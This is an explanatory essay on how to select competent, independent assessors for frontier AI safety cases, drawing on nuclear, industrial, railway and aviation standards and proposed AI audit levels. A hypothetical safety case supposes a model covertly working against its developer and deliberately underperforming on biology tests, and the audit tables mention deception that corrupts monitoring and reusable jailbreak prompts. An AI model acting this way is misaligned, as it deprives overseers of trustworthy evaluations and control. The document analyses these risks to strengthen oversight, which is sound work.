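# Choosing qualified and independent experts to judge AI safety cases

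## What an expert is asked to judge in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that wants to run the system writes it, and other people decide whether to believe it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that carmakers, healthcare bodies and the regulators of high-rise buildings later took it up.

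Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took up the idea of safety cases around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

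*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by staff at Anthropic, says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aims instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that ends in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Somebody has to check that argument, so the worth of a safety case depends a good deal on what that person knows and what ties they have to the developer.

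### Claim, argument, evidence

*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is a record of something that happened, such as a test result. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence makes the claim believable.

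For example, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked on a published safety case template about cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards off, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

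The argument is the part that authors most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues object that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A model's failure to invent a new attack in one test shows only that it failed in that test. Concluding "no risk" from that result takes several further steps, about how hard the testers tried and who will use the model, and a reader can dispute those steps only if the author has written them down.

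### Where judgment enters

A safety case needs expert judgment at four points. The first is the list of hazards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to find hazards by a thorough and systematic process, and expects the case to be "demonstrably complete" for its purpose. For frontier AI, nobody has settled what completeness would mean. Feakins and colleagues compare one framework that counts only catastrophes (thousands of deaths, or damage in the billions of dollars) with another that includes a model's ability to help with making weapons. They also ask when a model with a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard, and who decides. Test results help little here, because the expert is looking for hazards that the author of the case did not think of.

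An expert also has to judge how strong the tests were. A model's success at a dangerous task is fairly clear evidence that it has the ability, but its failure may just reflect weak testing, because better prompts, extra training, software tools or the removal of safeguards can all raise performance. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a motivated attacker could get out of a model. Its fastest automated tests took a few days. Full red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, could take several weeks, and even then the testers usually tried each scenario only once.

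More recently, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Scientific programmers call the underlying difficulty the oracle problem, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and so they can't check the output against it. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) gives this as a reason to have a domain expert judge whether the testing and other evidence are sufficient.

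The expert also has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, since a strong test can still test the wrong thing. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. They want reviewers to look for defeaters the way engineers look for hazards, mainly because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice what agrees with them.

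Small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components and found that an expert must be about 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole. If all seven must hold and each is independent of the rest, the confidences multiply, and 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, which most experts would think respectable, confidence in the whole drops to about 70%. Confidence could be higher if the case offered several different arguments for the same claim, instead of a chain in which every component must hold. But it is hard to see how an expert could justify saying 99.3% rather than 99% on a question about how strangers will use a model next year.

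The last thing an expert is asked to judge is the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can. British safety law uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the owner of a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues point out that the usual calculation, probability times severity, works poorly for existential catastrophes, because even a negligible probability yields an enormous risk. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, to define how much assurance is enough. An expert can estimate the remaining risk and name measures that the developer has not tried. But in established industries, the decision to accept the risk belongs to the risk owner, within limits that regulators and other affected parties help to set. Expertise in a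 subject such as virology does not entitle anyone to make that decision for the public.

### Who does what

The nuclear industry separates the main roles. Under the international standards that the Office for Nuclear Regulation summarises, the operator carries out and documents the safety assessment, someone independent verifies it, and the regulator receives it as part of licensing. Frontier AI needs slightly more roles, because so much of the evidence comes from specialist testers.

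| Role | What the role involves |
|---|---|
| Author | Writes the safety case and answers for its content; normally the developer |
| Evaluator | Tests the model or the developer's practices, and so supplies evidence |
| Assessor | Judges whether the safety case holds, and gives an opinion that others rely on |
| Auditor | Verifies the developer's claims and compares its practices with a standard |
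| Regulator | Decides under the law what the developer may do |

Actual usage is looser than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any evaluation or verification, and treats an audit as a systematic kind of assessment that, for frontier AI, relies on deep access to non-public information. OpenAI uses "embedded assessors" for outside researchers who spend much of their time testing. "Embedded evaluators" would be a plainer term for them, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees.

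The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The institute could report what a model did under test, as evidence, without vouching for the conclusion that a developer drew from it. One organisation may act as both evaluator and assessor, but it will then be judging a case that rests partly on its own tests, so somebody else should review those tests.

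### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several different things, which engineers distinguished long ago. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' professional body, formally defines these meanings for verification and validation, which is checking that developers built a system to its specification and that it does what its users need. The definitions here come from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005); IEEE has since issued a newer one (IEEE, 2025).

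Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tests and tools or check any they share with the developers. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, decide what to examine and how and when to do it, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the reviewers' budget, and so cannot withhold money from an unwelcome inquiry.

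An expert can have one kind of independence and lack another. For example, a main contractor might build part of a system and hire a separate firm to check the software. The firm's engineers are technically independent because they wrote none of the software, but they are less independent managerially because they report to the company whose work they are checking.

A NASA safety and quality office was independent of the Space Shuttle programme in management but not fully in funding. In National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee on Shuttle software found that the office, at the Johnson Space Center, reported to the centre's director but got part of its money for reviewing the software from the Shuttle programme.

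Reviewers can also remain financially independent while becoming less technically independent. IEEE describes reviewers with their own budget and management who work alongside the developers, read unfinished work and sit in on design inspections. They give feedback quickly, but they may also pick up the developers' assumptions, including the wrong ones.

NASA today requires all three. *SWE-141*, in its software handbook, also prohibits any actual or perceived conflict of interest between developer and reviewer. But the US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further a review team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to arrive. Different cases therefore call for different degrees of independence.

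### Competence for a particular judgment

An independent expert is of little use without understanding the question. Competence is the knowledge, skill and experience that a particular judgment needs, and a person shows it by evidence, not by a job title. The reviewer in *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* had an engineering degree and more than ten years in medical imaging, which closely matched the task of reviewing the requirements documentation of a program called 3dfim+. The same background would be much weaker evidence of that person's ability to judge, for example, the program's resistance to hackers.

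With frontier AI, the judgments in a single safety case require more varied expertise. A virologist may see at once that a model's answer would save a beginner months of work, but not know whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities. A machine-learning engineer may have the opposite strengths, so "AI safety expert" is too broad a description to use when choosing reviewers.

### The people who know the model best

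The people who best understand a frontier model are mostly the people who built it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out that people writing safety cases may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. Reviewers then have to find the argument in what may be hundreds of pages. Review by the developers alone would not be enough, because, as Barrett and colleagues argue, developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and finding the flaws takes outside challengers as well as internal ones.

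Outsiders see only what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while third parties free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need. Developers that do grant access negotiate each contract individually, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that offer generous access by past standards to four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, and may talk with the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

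Critics thought this was too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that the assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both sides may be right, but OpenAI can still decide what further access to grant, and a reviewer's technical independence does not make up for documents the reviewer never sees.

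### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants only its own employees to use it, for everyday research and programming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places internal use between research and external release, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The hypothetical developer writes a safety case whose top claim is that this internal use poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Three narrower claims support that top claim.

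(a) The model gives novices little help towards a biological weapon. The developer cites automated question sets and an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

(b) The developer's safeguards stop misuse. The evidence is a record of specialists' attempts to get past them and an account of what the monitoring caught.

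(c) The model does not covertly work against its developer. The argument for this claim follows the structure of Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The developer argues that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the model did not attempt it during a limited internal trial, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

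The claims depend on one another. If the model helps novices more than the uplift study suggested, the safeguards may still prevent harm. If the model works covertly against its developer, it might also have underperformed on purpose in the biology tests, and the evidence for claim (a) would be much weaker. The developer's staff wrote all three arguments and ran most of the tests, and no outsider has read the file yet.

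## Setting how independent the judge must be

Full independence costs money and, as the US Air Force told the Shuttle committee, delays the findings. Engineers therefore do not require it for everything. Their safety standards grade how much harm a failure could do, and require judges to be more independent of the people who did the work as the possible harm grows. Industrial safety systems, railway signalling and aircraft software each have a standard that does this, but the standards measure independence differently.

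### Person, department or organisation

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as the sensor, controller and valve that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure rises. Clause 8 of Part 1 requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge from evidence whether the system provides the protection expected of it.

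The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes functional safety assessment from an audit, which checks whether people followed the procedures, and from validation, which shows that the finished product meets its specification. Much like someone judging a safety case, a functional safety assessor must also decide whether the specification was good enough, and then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

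The standard defines three degrees of separation. An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and other resources.

Which of these a project needs depends on two gradings. The first grades the consequence of a failure from A to D. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, gives these examples: minor injury for A, serious permanent injury or one death for B, several deaths for C, and "very many people killed" for D. The second, the safety integrity level (SIL), is how reliable a protective function must be. If the function acts only when something goes wrong, it may fail up to about one time in ten at SIL 1, and less than one time in ten thousand at SIL 4. Companies use the consequence when they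 assess work such as the hazard analysis, and the SIL when they assess the design and construction of the protective system. The entries are the same either way, so one table can show both.

| Who assesses | Consequence A, or SIL 1 | Consequence B, or SIL 2 | Consequence C, or SIL 3 | Consequence D, or SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
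| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 | HR |

HR means "highly recommended", NR means "not recommended", and a dash means no recommendation either way. These terms work as defaults. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that, where the standard applies the same terms to design techniques, engineers must give a reason for leaving out a highly recommended measure and should justify using one that is not recommended. If the same rule applies to assessors, a company could give a SIL 4 assessment to another of its own departments, but only with a written reason that others can challenge.

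The numbered entries leave a choice. At SIL 3, either HR1 applies and an independent department is enough, or HR2 applies and the company needs an independent organisation. New technology, an unfamiliar design, complexity and a lack of experience with similar systems all favour HR2. A company could reasonably use another department for its twentieth near-identical shutdown system, but would have trouble defending that choice for its first, built around a new type of controller.

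An independent "organisation" also doesn't have to be a separate company. A large company may count its own safety group as one if the group has separate management and resources. A small company, however, may have to hire an outsider even where the table requires only an independent person. Intertek (2026) urges companies to recognise early when internal arrangements are unlikely to be enough for higher-risk claims. Intertek sells these assessments, so it has an obvious interest in that advice, but its warning about the delays of adding independence late in a project is fair.

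The second edition (IEC, 2010), which replaced the first, keeps these steps but marks them with X and Y instead of HR and NR. Lundteigen's course text for Norwegian engineering students still uses the 2010 edition.

### Roles on a railway project

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, explicitly requires a safety case and divides the work among several roles. Besides the designer, there is a verifier, who checks that the output of each stage meets that stage's requirements, and a validator, who judges whether the finished system meets its safety requirements and suits its intended use. An independent safety assessor, outside the project team, then separately judges whether the system is safe enough for its purpose.

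The standard grades signalling functions from Basic Integrity, the least demanding level, through SIL 1, 2 and 3 to SIL 4. The rules below come from NEN (2018), the Dutch publication of the standard's 2018 edition, and apply from system design to acceptance.

| Level | Designer | Verifier and validator | Independent safety assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Integrity | May not verify or validate the same system | May be one person; the validator may report to the project manager | Outside the project team; checks only the steps up to the choice of integrity level |
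| SIL 1 and 2 | As above | As above | Outside the project team; assesses the process and the system |
| SIL 3 and 4 | As above | May be one person; the validator may not report to the project manager | As for SIL 1 and 2 |

The rules differ little between levels. At every level, designers may not check their own work, and one person may both verify and validate if another competent person reviews the results. The only rule that tightens at SIL 3 is that the validator may no longer report to the project manager. That manager is usually responsible for the budget and the schedule, so a validator who reports to them has a reason to keep quiet about a problem found late.

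The assessor must not report to the project manager either, but may work for the supplier, the railway or the train operator. The company responsible for the railway must approve the assessor, who may then interview staff, watch tests and inspect equipment as well as read documents. In practice the assessor often comes from outside these organisations. Welle Donker (2026), writing for the consultancy Ricardo in *Safety Management*, reports that the assessment body European risk rules already require almost always takes on this role too.

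A new edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), came out in May 2026, but the previous one remains available until 31 May 2029, so projects may use either. The new edition's list of significant changes includes testing, software tools and cybersecurity, but not independence. The Slovak publication, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), has the clause on independence of roles under the same number and still includes a diagram for each level. The rules in the table therefore probably still hold.

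### A second pair of eyes in aircraft software

DO-178C assigns software a level based on how its failure could affect the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). For every level except E, the developer must meet a list of objectives, some of them "with independence". *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, accepts DO-178C as a way of showing compliance and expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their level. Rapita Systems, which supplies testing tools to the industry, gives these counts.

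| Software level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Other commonly used counts give 30, 18, 5 and 2 for the last column, three lower at every level. The standard's own tables have the exact numbers. On either count, level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more that require independence. So for the most dangerous software, aviation mostly adds a second person to check work that level B already requires.

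Independent verification of aircraft software requires only a second person. *DAL A*, a reference article on the earlier DO-178B, states that whoever verifies a requirement or a piece of code may not be the person who wrote it. DO-178C keeps that meaning and lets a software tool do some of the checking. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get problems corrected. But two engineers at neighbouring desks, with the same manager, can satisfy the rule for verification, and no objective requires someone from a different company. An aviation authority must still approve the aircraft.

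### What separation leaves open

The three standards protect against different failings. DO-178C guards against authors overlooking their own mistakes. EN 50129 guards against that and against pressure from a project manager who wants to finish on time. The highest level of independence in IEC 61508 goes further and guards against pressure from a whole organisation, at least if the company interprets "organisation" strictly.

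None of them stops the developer from paying the judge. Railways deal with some of the remaining ties through a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which sorts inspection bodies into types A, B and C by how closely they are connected to what they inspect. It is harder to write a rule about career ties. An assessor from another department who hopes to join the project manager's next team counts as independent under the tables above, and so does an outside consultant who hopes for the next contract.

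Shared assumptions are even harder to rule out. The draft of *EN 50129:2026* (2026) that CENELEC, the European standards body, circulated for comment defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". The role rules of the 2018 edition don't meet this definition, because they allow the supplier to employ the assessor, which puts both in the same commercial entity. They also contain no test of intellectual independence, such as whether two engineers think alike. Signalling engineers can accept this gap because they have learned from past accidents which assumptions fail. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and its few specialists use many of the same tests.

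The standards also set levels of independence for assessors, but they don't specify how much an assessor must examine. Lundteigen describes a typical functional safety assessment as a few days of preparation for one or two people, followed by a day or two of visits and interviews. The assessors spot-check the main documents. That may be enough for a pressure valve with a known design, but a fully independent assessor who spent the same amount of time on a frontier model could learn very little about it.

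### Grading access as well as distance

Researchers have tried to deal with that problem for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. Each level sets out how long the auditors stay, what they can see, what they would probably miss and how independent they must be.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss | Who audits, and on what terms |
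|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through a software interface; some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | One organisation or small team; standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals; safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited auditors; cooling-off periods between jobs, varied sources of income, disclosed terms |
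| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and to any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

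The auditors take less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1 they accept most of what the company tells them, and might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations in which the auditors must assume that a rich and determined organisation is trying to cheat, such as when they check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement.

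Auditors first receive the safety case at AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit can therefore supply evidence for a safety case, but it does not provide a basis for judging whether the case holds. AAL-2 is the lowest useful level for an assessor in the sense used here.

Higher assurance levels cost much more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year, if developers and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given large investments soon.

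Putting access and independence on one scale prevents a developer from claiming a high level by hiring a distinguished outsider and then showing that person almost nothing. But a single level may not show which part is missing. OpenAI's embedded evaluators may see source code and training data, which suggests a fairly high level, but according to Von Arx they cannot read internal messages, which the scheme includes only from AAL-3. An assessor would do better to describe access and independence separately, and give the level only as a summary, if at all.

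AAL-4 is also the only arrangement described so far that directly addresses shared assumptions, since it calls for several teams with no dependencies in common. But Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible today.

The scheme lacks a rule for choosing a level, which is what makes the IEC table useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't go much further because they think being more prescriptive would be neither desirable nor realistic yet. But they give two general reasons to choose a higher level. The first is greater concern about the risks, which resembles IEC's consequence grading. The second is that the company has strong incentives to cut corners, which the IEC table doesn't cover. A developer racing its competitors to release a model would need a more independent auditor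 than a developer under less pressure, even if their models were equally dangerous.

### Grading the three claims

If the hypothetical developer borrows the IEC table to decide who should judge its three claims, it has to ask for each claim how bad the consequences would be if that claim were false.

| Claim | What could happen if it is false | Consequence class | Assessor under the IEC table |
|---|---|---|---|
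| (a) The model gives novices little help towards a biological weapon | An attack that kills very many people | D | Independent organisation |
| (b) Safeguards stop misuse | Anything from a costly cyberattack that injures nobody to the attack in (a) | Below A, up to D | Anything from no requirement to an independent organisation |
| (c) The model does not covertly work against its developer | Anything from spoiled research to a catastrophe | Below A, up to D | Anything from no requirement to an independent organisation |

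Claim (a) is easy to place in the consequence table. The intended users are the developer's own employees, which makes an attack much less likely, but the table is based on how many people could die, not on how likely an attack is.

Claim (b) shows the first difficulty. IEC's examples count injuries and deaths, so they don't cover a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars but hurts nobody. The developer could use the SIL instead, since safeguards resemble a protective function in that they act when someone makes a dangerous request, and they either work or fail. If specialists tried 1,000 times to get past the safeguards and succeeded five times, the failure rate would be 0.5%. That falls within SIL 2, for which an independent person or department would be enough.

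That result would be badly misleading. A valve that sticks once in 200 demands will probably keep sticking at about that rate. But someone who finds a prompt that works on a language model can reuse and share it, so the failure rate might rise from 0.5% to nearly 100% in an afternoon. The specialists' success rate also depends as much on the specialists as on the safeguards.

A SIL also involves more than a failure rate. Calculations do not capture design mistakes well, so IEC 61508 prescribes working methods for each level, which Lundteigen explains are meant to keep the effect of such mistakes negligible. Frontier AI has no agreed list of methods that would make a safeguard "SIL 3", so it lacks this part of the grading as well as the failure rate.

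For claim (c), the developer can justify almost any level of independence. If it grades the most likely result of a little covert misbehaviour, perhaps some wasted research, a colleague from another team could review the argument. If it grades the worst outcome that experts take seriously, the claim belongs in class D. IEC intended its class descriptions only as examples, and an industry can write its own. The AI industry has not agreed on any, or on whether to grade the likely outcome or the worst one.

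Always counting the worst outcome would be the cautious choice, but it would put nearly every claim about a frontier model in class D, including claims about minor updates. The table would then no longer help anyone decide where to assign scarce outside experts. Class D also has no upper limit, so it treats an accident that kills a few hundred people the same as one that kills millions.

Some of the IEC method carries over. Novelty, complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs all favour HR2, and all three apply to a frontier model. So even if the developer settled on class C for claim (b), it should choose an independent organisation over another department. The claims also depend on one another, so a weak review of claim (c) would undermine a strong review of claim (a). It therefore makes sense to judge all three claims at the strictest grade of independence that any of them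 needs.

The largest weakness is that the developer grades how severe a failure would be, and so decides how independent its own judge must be. A company in a hurry will be tempted to choose class B. EN 50129 addresses this by having someone outside the project team check how the level was chosen, even at Basic Integrity, where the assessor does least. AI developers could copy that rule now, without waiting for agreed severity classes, by having an outside organisation review each claim's grade before anyone uses it to choose the assessors. In the hypothetical case, that reviewer should ask for an independent organisation to judge all three claims, with at least the AAL-2 access it would need to read the safety case.

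## Appointing an outside assessor, as railways do

Once the hypothetical developer accepts that an independent organisation should judge its safety case, it has to choose one, and other people need a reason to trust its choice. Railways in the European Union have a legal procedure for this. The EU introduced it in 2009, and the present rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which the Commission amended in 2015.

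Under the regulation, a company that wants to change something on the railway, known as the proposer, appoints an assessment body. That body examines how the proposer has dealt with the risks and gives an opinion. The proposer may be a train operator, a track manager, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. The change may be technical, operational or organisational, so introducing a new train or reorganising a maintenance department can call for an assessor.

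### Deciding whether a change needs an assessor

Suppose a train operator wants to fit new computer-controlled brakes. If a change has no effect on safety, the operator can skip the procedure. New brakes clearly do affect safety, so unless a national rule already settles the matter, the operator must decide by expert judgement whether the change is "significant". It considers six things:

- how bad the credible worst case would be if the system failed, allowing for safety barriers outside it;
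- how new the change is, both to the railway sector and to the company making it;
- how complex the change is;
- whether the company could monitor the system throughout its life and step in;
- whether the company could go back to the old system;
- what the change adds up to when combined with other recent changes that the company judged not significant.

The last criterion makes it harder to avoid assessment by splitting a big change into small ones. But the regulation gives no thresholds or weights for any of the six. If the operator decides that its new brakes are not a significant change, it needs no assessment body and only has to keep documents that justify the decision.

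Even when there is an assessment body, it does not review this decision. According to Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, guidance for the European Union Agency for Railways, each country's railway safety regulator, the national safety authority, can check the operator's reasons during its ordinary supervision. By then the new brakes may already be in use.

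### Examining the process and its results

If the change is significant, the operator must appoint the body at the earliest appropriate stage. Jovicic would prefer the body to start work before the risk assessment has its first results, while the operator can still correct mistakes easily.

The operator does the risk assessment itself. It defines the system, lists all reasonably foreseeable hazards, and then shows in one of three ways that each risk is acceptable:

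- **Code of practice.** The operator follows a written set of rules that the railway sector widely recognises as controlling the hazard.
- **Reference system.** The operator compares the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use under similar conditions.
- **Explicit estimate.** The operator estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with criteria based on law.

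The regulation sets maximum rates for some technical failures. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many victims, the operator need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have one such failure in about 200 years. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. The operator must also show that it has controlled design mistakes.

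The assessment body is not allowed to tell the operator which of the three ways to use. It judges whether the operator followed the process correctly and whether the results are good enough for the system to meet its safety requirements. If it checked only the process, it could approve a hazard list that left out the worst hazard.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use 01* sets out how the body should work. The body first reads the operator's documents, then plans where to look most closely. It need not show the operator this plan in detail, since the operator might then focus on the areas it expects the body to check. It also judges for itself which risks are most serious, whatever rating the operator gave them.

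For the most serious risks, the body carries out a "vertical slice", following a risk through every step of the process. With the new brakes, it might start from the hazard that the software releases them without a command. It would check how the operator found that hazard, what safety requirement the operator set, and whether the engineers met it. Elsewhere the body can work from samples. It may interview staff, watch work, and check whether the risk assessment team is qualified and large enough.

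The body should promptly report any problem it finds, but it may not say how to solve it. Jovicic allows general advice that would suit any similar project, such as how to interpret a standard. Advice on which brake design to choose would compromise the body's independence, because the body would later be judging its own suggestion.

### Who may overrule whom

The body ends its work with a safety assessment report. The report must identify the body, describe its plan and the limits of its work, list any failures to comply, and state its conclusions. Jovicic adds that the report should record every point on which the proposer still disagrees.

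The operator decides whether and how to take the assessment body's conclusions into account, and may go ahead with its brakes even if the body thinks them unsafe. But it must justify and document each disagreement, and then declare in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level.

| Who | What they may do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Reject the body's conclusions and accept the change | Must give written reasons and sign the declaration |
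| Assessment body | Choose what to examine and report unresolved problems | Cannot stop the change or prescribe a solution |
| National safety authority | Ask for more checks when it authorises a vehicle or another main part of the railway | Must first demonstrate a substantial safety risk |
| Notified body, which certifies that equipment meets EU technical specifications | Refuse the declaration where those specifications required the risk assessment | Must justify and document its doubts |
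| Another assessment body | Examine how a new use differs from the accepted one | Cannot reopen the report for the same system under the same conditions |

The limit on the national safety authority is the most surprising of these, because it puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which usually knows less about the system than the company does. The limit is there to help trade. Before the common rules, a manufacturer might have to repeat its safety demonstration in each country, and the EU wanted one assessment to count everywhere. The regulator therefore has to be able to rely on assessors it did not choose, which is why the rules on their competence matter so much.

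### Competence and accreditation

The regulation requires an assessment body to know risk management, the technical field of the change, and how to apply or audit safety and quality management systems. It needs the last because it checks only a sample of the operator's work and has to judge whether the rest is likely to be sound.

The body must also be accredited, meaning that an authorised organisation has formally confirmed that it is competent and impartial within a defined scope. The scope may include one or more areas, such as infrastructure, energy, signalling, rolling stock, traffic operation and maintenance. A separate area covers whether a system fits safely into the railway as a whole. Jovicic suggests that every body could be accredited in this area and at least one technical area, since a brake can work perfectly and still be too weak to stop a train within the distance between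 signals.

These requirements apply to the body as a whole, not to each employee. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use Nr 03* explains that this is enough as long as the body can put together a competent team for each project. It may hire outside experts to work under its own management. The guidance also says that the body has to understand how the railway works and be expert in judging risk assessments, but need not have the same technical knowledge as the proposer.

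Each country's national accreditation body checks all this in at least three ways. It reviews evidence of the competence of the assessing company's staff, reviews or monitors a sample of the company's work, and interviews some of the staff. The accreditation body chooses whom to interview, because a company would naturally put forward its best people.

Accreditation bodies keep checking the assessors they have approved. If an assessor is no longer competent or seriously breaches its duties, the accreditation body must restrict, suspend or withdraw its accreditation. A national safety authority that finds poor work can complain to the accreditation body. Accreditors from other countries also evaluate each national accreditation body.

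The railway regulation relies on ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The standard's latest edition also requires assessors to observe each of their inspectors at work unless they have enough other evidence of the inspector's competence. The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, lists this as a minor change from the 2012 edition, which referred to observing inspectors "on-site".

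In a second route, called recognition, a public body other than the national accreditor applies the same criteria. It suits train operators and track managers that want to use their own assessors, because the national safety authority already examines their safety management systems. Recognition lasts at most five years, unless it comes with a safety certificate or authorisation, in which case it lasts as long as that document.

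### When an in-house body qualifies

An accredited assessor can come from the same company whose work it assesses. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defines three types of inspection body. Type A is fully independent and may not, for example, train clients in how to carry out a risk assessment. Type B belongs to a larger organisation and works only for that organisation. Type C may be part of a company active in the field and may also assess for others.

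The railway regulation accepts all three. Each must be independent of the design, risk assessment, manufacture, supply, installation, operation and maintenance of the system under assessment, and free of financial and other pressure that could affect its judgement. Once accredited or recognised, a train operator's own assessment unit could therefore judge the new brakes if it had no part in choosing, running or maintaining them.

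Jovicic defends in-house assessors because some railway fields have so few experts that a proposer cannot always find one outside the companies involved. He thinks competence may then matter more than full independence. Frontier AI has the same shortage, so developers could make the same argument for using their own staff. However, railways allow an in-house body to do the assessment only after somebody outside the company has checked that body. AI developers' internal review teams have usually had no such check, and the railway example supports relying on them only after they have had one.

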